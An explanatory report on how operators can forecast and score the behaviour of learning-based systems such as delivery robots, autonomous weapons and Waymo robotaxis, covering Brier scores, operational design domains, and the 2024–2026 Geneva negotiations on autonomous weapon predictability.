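# Predicting how AI systems behave in different environments: what accuracy operators can reach and how to demonstrate it

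## What it means to predict a learning-based system

Predicting an AI system means stating, before it runs, what it will do in a particular place or on a particular job, and how sure one is. People make such forecasts, often without writing them down, whenever they send a delivery robot down a street, set off in a driverless car, launch a weapon that picks its own targets or give a software agent access to a company's files. The operator is the person who decides where and when to use the system and who answers for that use. The developer, who designed and trained the system, is usually someone else and may know a great deal about it but very little about the place where it will be used. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a digest of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists technology developers, system operators,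 military commanders and political leaders as separate actors behind a single use of force.

A learning-based system's behaviour comes from patterns fitted to data rather than rules written by hand. Hand-written software can fail too, but an engineer can trace its rules and check what it will do with a given input. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why that method does not work for neural networks, the technique behind most of today's capable AI. A network's behaviour emerges from up to trillions of numbers set during training, so inspecting the code does not show what the system will do.

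The same paper describes an experiment with a simple video game in which a program had to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program reached it every time. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. The program had learned the rule "go right", which in training had given the same results as "get the coin". Someone with perfect records of the training runs would have wrongly forecast near-certain success on the new levels, because nobody knew that success depended on the coin's position.

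A system's design alone does not determine how predictable it is. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that any robot's predictability also depends on its environment, how it interacts with that environment and how complex its task is, so a robot that is predictable in one place may not be in another.

"Environment" has two senses. The physical environment is the light, weather, terrain, objects, people and sensor conditions around the system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes forecasting AI performance as a research field, gives the example of a driverless car heading for the mountains in rain and fog, whose passengers want to know before they leave whether it will get them there safely. The information environment is the data, messages, instructions, tools and signals that the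 system receives, including any that other people plant or alter. For a software agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software, this may be nearly the only environment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against changes that preserve meaning and that a human clerk would easily adjust to, such as a database returning its fields in a different order, dates arriving in another format, or a tool's parameter getting a new name. An operator can see fog, but may not notice a renamed parameter until the agent fails.

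### Three kinds of predictability

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) treats a system as more predictable the better people can say in advance what it will do. This includes correct behaviour as well as errors, since a system can do what its design implies and still produce a result that nobody foresaw at deployment. The definition is broad, so people who agree that a system is "predictable" may mean different things.

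*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study of military AI, divides predictability into three kinds. Technical predictability concerns whether the system will perform as it did in testing. Operational predictability concerns what the system will do in a particular deployment, given the terrain, weather, people and data it meets there. The predictability of outcomes concerns the effects of what the system does.

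A system can be technically predictable even when the outcome of using it is not. The ICRC discusses the example of an anti-radar loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it detects a certain type of radar signal, then flies at the source and explodes. If it always does this, and only in response to the right signal, its technical predictability is excellent. But the person who launches it still does not know which radar it will hit, where or when it will strike, or whether civilians will be nearby. That person therefore cannot foresee the outcome, as the law of war may require a commander to do.

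Weapons of this kind generally run on simple hand-written rules, so the uncertainty does not come from learning. Any system that acts when its surroundings trigger it will be hard to predict in the operational sense if those surroundings are hard to predict. The ICRC believes machine learning adds a further difficulty because it also obscures the process inside the system. A developer's test report is evidence about technical predictability. The report alone does not justify an operator's forecast of how the system will behave in a particular deployment, though the forecast may be reliable if conditions resemble those of the test.

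### What the forecast is about

Even for a fixed deployment, an operator can forecast three things: the average success rate over all runs in some period, the success rate under named conditions such as fog, and the outcome of the next run.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates why the average is seldom enough. Six imaginary driverless systems all succeed on 62.5% of journeys, so a buyer who saw only the average would think them equally good. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is, so a forecaster who knows that one fact can predict quite well which journeys will fail. For two more systems, the forecaster needs both facts. The last two fail in ways that no simple formula based on winding roads and fog could capture. An operator who can choose which journeys to allow would much prefer one of the first two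 systems, since restricting the roads or weather it drives in would avoid most of its failures.

The ICRC makes a related distinction between reliability, meaning how often a system fails, and predictability, meaning how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Published performance figures mostly measure reliability. Rabanser and colleagues criticise evaluations of software agents for focusing on the mean success rate, which is the same for an agent that fails on a recognisable class of tasks and one that fails equally often at random.

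Single runs are the hardest target both to forecast and to check. A run either succeeds or fails, so one failure can't show whether an operator's 70% estimate of success was accurate. Checking that requires a record of many such forecasts and a method of scoring them.

### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose a delivery robot succeeds in 95% of its runs in clear air and 50% in fog. The air is clear in 80% of runs, so the robot succeeds in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% of runs overall. Two operators forecast the chance that each run succeeds. Operator A knows the overall rate and says 86% each time. Operator B checks the weather and says 95% in clear air and 50% in fog. Assume these rates are known exactly; how many test runs it takes to learn them is a separate problem.

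Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the runs given an 80% chance of success do succeed. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group forecasts of similar probability, take the gap in each group between the average forecast and the actual success rate, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. A and B are both perfect by this measure, because A's 86% forecast and B's two forecasts each match the success rate of the runs they cover. B therefore scores no better than A for having taken the weather into account.

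Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate the runs that succeed from those that fail. It is the share of all pairs of one successful and one failed run in which the successful run received the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. A gives every run the same forecast, so every pair is a tie and its score is 0.5, the same as chance. B scores about 0.80. However, discrimination depends only on the order of the forecasts, not on their values. If B had forecast 20% in clear air and 10% in fog, its score would still be about 0.80, but the forecasts would be useless to anyone deciding whether to send the robot out.

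The Brier score takes in both properties. It goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who observed that people had been arguing over how to verify weather forecasts for more than half a century, in good part because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

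Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of runs, pᵢ is the probability of success that the operator stated for run i, and yᵢ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens. (Rabanser and colleagues report one minus this figure, so in their results higher is better.)

If the true chance of success is q and the operator says p, the expected score is

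q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the run's outcome is. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero when p equals q. An operator who wants a good score can therefore do no better than report the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Operator A forecasts 0.86, the chance of success across all runs, so its expected score is 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.120. Operator B's expected score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on a clear run and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on a foggy one, which averages to 0.088 when weighted by how often each occurs. The improvement of about 0.032 comes from checking the weather.

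Another operator could beat B only by knowing something else that helps predict whether the robot will succeed. Suppose that half of the foggy runs cross loose gravel, where the robot succeeds 10% of the time, and the other half stay on tarmac, where it succeeds 90% of the time. A third operator who also checked the ground would lower the expected score on foggy runs from 0.25 to 0.09, and the overall score to 0.056. But if the failures in fog are truly random, further checks will not improve the score, just as the best possible forecaster of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time still scores 0.21. An operator cannot tell from B's results alone which of these is the case.

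*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* formally defines a system's unpredictability relative to a specified set of forecasters, as the lowest expected score that any of them could reach. The set is limited by the data, computing power or other resources its members have. Spazian and colleagues take a similar position in a military context. They hold that predictability varies with the operator's capacity to understand the system and with the surroundings, and that it is not a fixed or universally measurable quality. A claim that a system is predictable is therefore incomplete unless it states who is predicting and what they know.

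### When the fog comes in

The season then changes, and 60% of runs are now foggy. The robot is unchanged and still succeeds in 95% of clear runs and 50% of foggy ones. Both operators forecast as before.

| | Fog in 20% of runs | Fog in 60% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's overall success rate | 86% | 68% |
| Expected Brier score, operator A (always 86%) | 0.120 | 0.250 |
| Expected Brier score, operator B (95% or 50%) | 0.088 | 0.169 |

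Operator A now does no better than someone who says 50% every time. A's forecasts are no longer calibrated, because they put the chance of success at 86% and the robot succeeds 68% of the time. B's forecasts are still perfectly calibrated, but B's score has nearly doubled.

The formula adds 0.18², or about 0.032, to A's score for the error of 18 percentage points. If A had noticed the new season and switched to 68%, the score would still have been 0.218. Most of the worsening in A's score, and all of it in B's, comes from the larger share of foggy runs, which are nearly impossible to predict from the weather alone. A rising Brier score can therefore mean that the forecaster has become worse or that the runs have become harder to predict. Two operators' scores are comparable only if both forecast the same runs, or at least runs of the same difficulty.

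A statement such as "operators can predict this system with 90% accuracy" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the target, the conditions and the score. It might mean that the system succeeds nine times in ten, or that operators who predict whether each run will succeed are right nine times in ten. Being right that often need not take much skill, since in the first season an operator who predicted success for every run would have been right 86% of the time without knowing anything about fog. The statement might also describe some score on stated probabilities, in an unspecified mix of weather.

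The most common mistake is to confuse the system's success rate with the accuracy of forecasts about it. The two can vary independently. If a robot fails on every run, a forecaster who predicts a 0% chance of success each time gets a perfect Brier score of 0. Raising a robot's success rate in fog from 10% to 50% would improve the robot but make it less predictable.

The Brier score barely distinguishes an operator who ignores a rare disaster from one who predicts its risk correctly, although that may be the only difference people near the machine care about. Suppose the machine fails disastrously once in a thousand runs. An operator who declares failure impossible will have an expected score of 0.001000, and one who states the risk correctly will have 0.000999. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, an engineer at the University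 of Pennsylvania, contrasts machine-learning researchers, who may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, with people in safety-critical work, who look for error rates of one in a billion. For failures that rare, an operator needs a limit on the failure rate itself. The severity of failures is a separate matter, and Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety measures out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

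### Shifts and declared limits

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. The foggy season is a mild case because only the mix of weather changed, and B coped by having a correct figure for each kind. If the new fog were also denser than any in the tests, and the robot's success rate in it fell to 30%, B's prediction of 50% would be 20 points too high on every foggy run, and B would not find out until failures began to accumulate. Smoke from a nearby fire would be worse, because B has no figure for smoke. Spazian and colleagues count discrepancies between development data and deployment data among the most common data problems in military autonomous systems. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, treat novel situations as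 something a safety case must address throughout a system's life, partly by detecting inputs unlike those in the training data.

The usual defence is to list the conditions in which the system is meant to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. For the delivery robot, the list might permit runs only in clear air. The operator could then give every permitted run a 95% chance of success and expect a score of 0.0475, without changing the robot. But this rule would cancel one in five runs in the first season and three in five in the second. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that a system that is far from robust can still be useful if people can tell in advance where it will work. The ICRC likewise holds that limits on a system's task, area and hours of operation can make the consequences of its use more predictable.

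How much protection the list gives depends on whether it names the conditions that matter. A careful engineer would think of fog, but someone writing operating conditions for the coin game would be less likely to include "the coin is on the right". The operator must also be able to tell when the system is about to leave the listed conditions. For the robot, that means deciding whether a thin morning mist counts as fog.

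## The case that open environments defeat prediction

Several humanitarian and disarmament organisations argue that in war, outside a few closed settings, nobody can reliably list the conditions that affect how an autonomous weapon behaves or keep the weapon within them. Much of their language is legal, but their argument depends on the claim that the person who activates such a weapon cannot foresee what it will do in surroundings that keep changing.

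The fullest version of this case is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of December 2025. The ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. The weapon's sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radio signals, and it attacks when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of, for example, one type of military vehicle. The definition includes weapons that contain no AI, such as landmines.

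### All possible strikes

A gunner who aims at a building knows what the shell is meant to hit, and when. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses only a description of the target, and what matches it depends on the surroundings. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

The law of war nevertheless places its duties on people. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, and must take all feasible precautions. The ICRC argues that each duty calls for human judgement about the particular attack. Since no person has to act between activation and strike, the user must make this judgement at activation. That judgement must cover "any and all possible strikes", whoever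 or whatever triggers them, over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and allow for every relevant change the user could reasonably foresee.

An average success rate would not satisfy this duty, and neither would a separate rate for each kind of weather, because the user's claim covers every strike. Suppose each strike has a 99% chance of being lawful, independently of the others. For a weapon limited to five strikes, the chance that all are lawful is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. For fifty strikes, it is about 61%. Real strikes are not independent, and a single unforeseen event, such as refugees driving into the area in vehicles that match the profile, could make many of them unlawful together.

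How long a forecast stays accurate depends on the target. A warship or a tank is what lawyers call a military objective by nature, and it will almost certainly still be one an hour after the weapon is activated. A civilian truck is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, so a weapon programmed to target trucks of that shape may hit a family fleeing in the same model. People's status is even harder to predict. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it and fire may produce similar sensor readings, and that a fighter can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

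The ICRC concludes that the user of an autonomous weapon can judge all its possible strikes only under strict limits. It wants states to restrict these weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, to limit the area, duration and number of attacks, and to keep the weapons away from civilians. It also wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off or, where that is not feasible, the weapon to destroy or disable itself. The ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people.

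Limits help because they reduce the number of situations to examine. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no facts could affect what a weapon hits, such as whether civilians are present, whether it is raining and whether the enemy is jamming signals. These facts can combine in 1,048,576 ways. If the user can fix twelve of them in advance, 256 combinations remain, few enough to examine.

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit a weapon if no limits would make its effects foreseeable enough. The ban would cover weapons whose functioning and effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind. A weapon could be banned because of its design, if nobody could foresee its effects even in normal use, or because of the circumstances of its use. The same weapon might therefore be acceptable on an empty stretch of sea but prohibited in a town.

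### What learning adds

None of these steps requires machine learning, but it makes the user's task harder. Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, proposes a practical test. Before launch, users should be able to describe the external conditions that will make the weapon apply force (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021, *Article 36 Podcast episode 5*). They need not understand every line of code, just as people can use video-call software without knowing how it works.

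A weapon that learned its target profile from examples may fail this test. Minor and colleagues imagine one trained to recognise tanks. Its user can say it attacks things that look like tanks, but does not know which features it responds to. The coin game shows how easily people can name the wrong feature.

Some systems also keep learning after activation. Article 36 regards this as plainly unacceptable in a target profile, since the user cannot describe a profile that does not exist yet. Learning after activation also undermines the legal review, because the reviewers examined a weapon that behaved differently. Engineers can prevent the problem by freezing a network's weights before deployment, although the network remains just as opaque.

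The ICRC does not separate these two problems. In its legal analysis, it is most concerned about weapons whose functioning can change after an attack begins. But in its recommendations, it lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable, which would include a weapon with a fixed image classifier. It supports this wider claim by reasoning about opacity and offers no measurements of how well users predict what such weapons do.

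Its argument about swarms has a similar gap. Many drones reacting to one another may behave in ways nobody designed, so the ICRC says forecasts would have to rest on probability distributions tied to the expected inputs. It then finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. But a probability is still a forecast, and it can be useful, as operator B's figures for clear air and fog were. The commander's real difficulty would be a lack of good figures for the inputs.

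In war, some of those inputs come from an enemy. The ICRC mentions hacking, false signals, decoys and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. This premise is harder to answer than the others because an enemy who discovers a weakness will try to bring about the conditions that expose it, whereas fog does not become more frequent because a robot handles it badly. Prewar test results may therefore be a poor guide to how often those conditions will occur.

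### How the wording changed in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on.

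An early version of the text called on states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The chair later removed this passage, and Human Rights Watch asked the group to restore it, calling these qualities "essential to ensuring human control over the use of force is meaningful". The organization also wanted explicit bans on weapons that target people and on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control.

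The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) recommends that states ensure that the weapons' effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use", partly by limiting targets, duration, area and the number of attacks. It does not use the word "predictable". A separate prohibition covers the use of weapons whose "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The draft also recommends that a weapon not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would allow small changes, but the draft does not define a significant one.

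In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots pressed for stronger language. In *Box IV* (2026), its statement on the part of the text that covers testing, reviews and training, the coalition argued that understanding a weapon's effects depends on the four qualities the chair had deleted. It also wanted states to turn the text into a binding treaty.

The draft report of July 2026 brought back a predictability requirement. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 32 of the draft kept the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. Paragraphs 38 and 39 covered a weapon's whole life cycle, including testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". Paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the weapon's "operation and functioning",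 whereas the deleted passage had required them of the weapon's effects.

Introducing a revised draft at the group's last session, on 3 September, in den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not accept these as agreed terms in the law of war, or as having a shared meaning. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting. He kept the paragraph and added clarifications, but he also weakened it. He explained that understanding is "difficult to ensure", so the draft would now ensure only that the matter "can be understood". A weapon could meet that standard even if the soldiers who use it have never understood it. In another United Nations transcript from the session, Australia asks for the word "realistic" to be restored to the paragraph on testing.

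The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it the following week, listing prohibitions, a requirement of human control and judgement, and measures to reduce risk. He said these measures rested on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances can be understood". In the same transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria regretted that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Another United Nations transcript shows that, shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and the word "must" only restated duties that each state already had.

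Before the review conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting treaty negotiations, but they did not succeed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, names Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations.

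The December rolling text contains no probability, error rate or level of confidence. Neither the ICRC's account of the July draft nor in den Bosch's account of the final report mentions one. The accuracy required of an operator's forecast depends on how readers interpret "adequately" and "can be understood".

### Effects and functioning

The move from a duty about effects to one about functioning could change what an operator has to forecast, from the outcomes of using a system to its technical behavior. A developer can study much of that behavior on a test range, but outcomes also depend on who and what is in the area.

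Suppose a weapon strikes every truck of one model that comes within range and nothing else, so its functioning is perfectly predictable. On the day of activation, the army is using 19 of the 20 trucks of that model in the area. If each truck is equally likely to come within range, 1 strike in 20 will hit civilians. Two days later, families have fled in some of the trucks and the army is using only 12 of the 20. Now 8 strikes in 20 will hit civilians, although the weapon is working exactly as it did in testing.

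Anti-personnel landmines, for example, function about as predictably as a weapon can, exploding when someone steps on them. States first tried to manage the danger in 1980 and 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could remain active. In 1997 an overwhelming majority of states decided that these rules were not enough and banned the mines. They objected to the effects, because the person who laid a mine could not know whether a soldier or a child would step on it.

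A flaw in a weapon's functioning also doesn't always have harmful effects. A gun that sometimes fires at floating debris may harm nobody on an empty sea. An operator can therefore meet a duty about effects partly by choosing where to use a weapon, without getting better at forecasting its behaviour. Under a duty about functioning, the operator would need better evidence about the weapon itself, but test reports might be enough even if nobody had examined the place of use.

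### Soldiers, bombs and ship defences

Soldiers misjudge what they see, bombs go astray, and no commander can foresee everything troops will do, so critics can fairly ask why the law should require more foresight about a machine. The law uses words such as "feasible" and "expected", and the ICRC does not ask for perfection. Minor and colleagues also accept that machines break down. If a bomb malfunctions, they say, the user may have expected in good faith that it would work, and the inquiry turns to the manufacturer.

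The comparison with bombs is limited because the user of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, even when it works perfectly. A stray bomb misses a target that someone chose, and trials can show how far such bombs usually fall from the aim point.

Soldiers are a closer comparison. A commander who sends a patrol to stop enemy trucks also leaves open which truck it will attack, and cannot list every possible shot. The ICRC's reasoning suggests that the commander's forecast need not cover every case, because a soldier who meets something unexpected can judge it on the spot and is legally responsible for doing so. That is persuasive against a weapon that only matches readings to a fixed profile. But it assumes that the soldier's judgement will be better than the weapon's, which the ICRC does not measure. Russia also gave no figures when it told the September meeting that autonomous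 weapons could significantly reduce harm.

Under the law's rule on precautions, attackers who have a choice of weapons must take feasible steps to minimise civilian harm, which involves comparing those weapons. The ICRC observes that this may oblige them to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike. But the same rule could favour the autonomous weapon if the only alternative were inaccurate artillery. A ban on unpredictable weapons would rule out that comparison. Its supporters could reply that a user who cannot predict a weapon's effects has no basis for making the comparison.

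Another objection comes from existing practice, which the ICRC itself describes. For years, armed forces have used rapid-firing guns that shoot down incoming missiles (close-in weapon systems) and similar defenses for vehicles (active protection systems). Today's autonomous weapons typically attack only objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time.

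The argument gives reasons to expect forecasts to get worse as armed forces relax the limits on autonomous weapons, but it does not show that these weapons are unpredictable everywhere. It also leaves open where, between a ship's gun and a drone over a city, forecasts become too poor to rely on. The ICRC would limit the weapons to targets that are military by nature and to places where no civilians are present. Its reasons are legal, and trials of users' forecasts might show that the limits should be looser or tighter. The supervised systems are imperfect evidence that people can predict such weapons, because a supervisor who cancels a strike has corrected a bad forecast before it did any harm.

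### What "sufficiently" could mean

The ICRC wants users to be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", but gives no figure. A government that adopted the phrase would have to decide what evidence to accept.

It could ask users to explain before launch what will trigger the weapon and what will not, as Article 36 does. This would expose users who have no idea, but not those who are confidently wrong, as anyone would have been if they had explained that the program in the coin game was looking for the coin. It might also exclude users who can forecast well without an explanation. Operator B, for example, knew how often the delivery robot failed in fog without needing to know why.

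A probability would be easier to test. The government might require that 99.9% of strikes under the declared operating conditions hit lawful targets. It would then have to decide whether the figure applied to each strike or to a whole operation, and whether hitting an empty truck counted the same as hitting a full bus. It would also have to choose the mix of test environments, since the average could be 99.9% even if the rate were far lower in the hour after refugees arrive.

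The argument from all possible strikes fits best with a different standard, under which the user need not know which strike will happen as long as every strike that could happen would be lawful. A ship's gun on an empty sea might meet this standard, even though nobody knows which missile will come. The user does not need a probability for each outcome, but does need confidence that they have thought of every outcome, which is harder to justify in a larger or busier area. The words "reasonably foreseeable" excuse a user for missing what nobody could have expected, but do not specify how hard the user should have looked.

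For learning-based weapons, much depends on whether explanation is a requirement in its own right. The ICRC says users must be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects, which suggests that it is. In that case, a weapon whose effects users could not explain would remain prohibited however accurately they forecast them. But the ICRC also writes that predicting the effects "entails" understanding the sensors and the target profile, so understanding may only be a means to prediction. If so, a long record of accurate forecasts in the conditions of use could replace it, and trials could settle much of the dispute.

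## The case that prediction works inside tested conditions

Military testers, aviation regulators and driverless-car engineers mostly concede that nobody can predict how a learning-based system will behave everywhere it might be used. Instead, they define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, test it across those conditions and refuse to use it outside them. The operator then needs accurate predictions only for conditions that someone has already sampled.

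The ICRC's limits on area, duration and targets are based on much the same idea, as is the use of the ship's gun on an empty sea. The engineers also claim that measurement can show where to set the limits, and that the limits can include places as busy as a city street.

### Drawing the boundary

The method starts with a list of parameters and their ranges. For the delivery robot, the list might include visibility of at least 50 metres, slopes of up to 8%, tarmac or gravel, and day or night. A sensor or a person must be able to check each entry. "Good weather" would not work, because two operators could read it differently.

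The engineers then divide the listed conditions into regions and check that the test data cover them all. Four bands of visibility, three types of surface, two classes of slope, and day or night make 48 regions. If the team collects 1,000 runs of the robot in ordinary operation, and one in a hundred happens at night, in fog and on gravel, only about ten runs will cover that combination.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this problem in its guidance on machine learning, a concept paper whose second issue appeared in 2024. EASA asks a company seeking approval to define the machine-learning component's operating conditions parameter by parameter. The company must also show that its data are complete, meaning that they cover the whole declared space, and representative, meaning that they have roughly the same mix of conditions as real use. The thousand ordinary runs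 are representative but barely complete. A set with equal numbers of runs in all 48 regions would be complete but unrepresentative, because it would include as many foggy nights on gravel as clear noons on tarmac.

Measuring each region separately gets round the conflict. If sᵣ is the success rate in region r, and wᵣ is the share of real runs that fall in that region, the overall rate is

S = Σ wᵣ × sᵣ

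Engineers call these shares the operational profile. The robot's 86% was a sum of this kind with two regions, and when the foggy season came, an operator needed only the new shares to calculate the new rate of 68%. This works as long as the success rate within a region does not depend on something missing from the list. In fog, the robot's success rate differed greatly between gravel and tarmac, so a new delivery route with more gravel would have made the forecast wrong even if the weather had stayed the same.

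The remaining steps take place during use. The system or its operator must notice when conditions leave the declared range, and the system must then fall back to a safe state. Neither is trivial. Suppose the operator allows runs only in clear air, where the robot succeeds 95% of the time, but the fog sensor misses one foggy run in ten. With fog on 20% of runs, the rule lets through 80 clear runs and 2 foggy ones out of every 100, and the success rate of permitted runs is

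(0.80 × 95% + 0.02 × 50%) / 0.82 = 93.9%

In the foggy season it lets through 40 clear runs and 6 foggy ones, and the rate drops to 89.1%. The forecast for permitted runs gets worse as the forbidden condition becomes more common, even though the robot, the rule and the sensor have not changed.

Which state is safe also depends on where the system operates. A delivery robot can usually stop and wait, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so a learned component in the cockpit needs a conventional system or a pilot ready to take over. Even a car cannot safely stop on a railway crossing.

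### The Pentagon's version

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies the method to weapons. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will behave as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" using realistic and "practicable" countermeasures. Testing must also show that the weapon completes its attacks within time, area and other limits that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do this must break off the attack or get further input from its operator.

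Commanders, for their part, must use a weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing and certification. Most new kinds of autonomous weapon also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. If the algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures later differ substantially from what those officials approved, the weapon needs a new review. (Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.)

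The phrase about adaptive adversaries partly answers the ICRC's point that an enemy will look for the conditions that expose a weakness. Testers can play the enemy and look for those conditions first. But they can try only the countermeasures they think of, and to decide which are "practicable" they have to guess what an opponent will be able to do in a few years.

Like the drafts in Geneva, the directive contains no error rate or confidence level. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". It also allows for testing to miss some unintended behaviour, by requiring proof before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct any discovered in operation.

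According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive, last updated in January 2023. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked what would offset them if the new version "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". Even if the list of permitted conditions stayed the same, a shorter test programme would leave more of them with few or no test runs, and forecasts for those conditions would be guesswork.

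### Waymo's record

The best-documented use of the method is Waymo's robotaxi service in the United States. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless cars in chosen areas of several cities and decides which roads they use and in what weather.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to the end of January 2025. The study is Waymo's own research, but its crash data come from reports that federal rules require the company to file. For the human benchmark, the researchers divided the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove, matching Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. They sorted crashes into eleven types.

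Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes overall than the human benchmark on each of three measures: any reported injury, airbag deployment, and suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction came from collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Those causing injury were 96% less frequent than the benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those setting off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell significantly, as did single-vehicle and secondary crashes. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

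Waymo has since extended the count to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over that distance, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse. The injury crashes break down as follows.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
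| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Side-to-side with another vehicle | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

These figures allow a rough test of forecasting. In 2025, a reader of the journal article could have correctly predicted that injury crashes at intersections would stay 96% below the benchmark. The corresponding airbag figure is now 95%, inside the published interval. The new total includes the old miles, but nearly four-fifths of the miles are new, driven with newer software and on more streets.

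Comparing Waymo's crash rates across cities provides another check. Its cars had about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles combined. At that rate, they would have had about 14 injury crashes over the miles they drove in Austin and 6 over those in Atlanta. The published rates imply about 11 and 7, and the differences are within the variation expected by chance with such small numbers. The human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71 per million miles across the five cities, while Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86. An operator that adds a similar city therefore has some reason to expect a similar average rate, at least if it chooses the streets as carefully.

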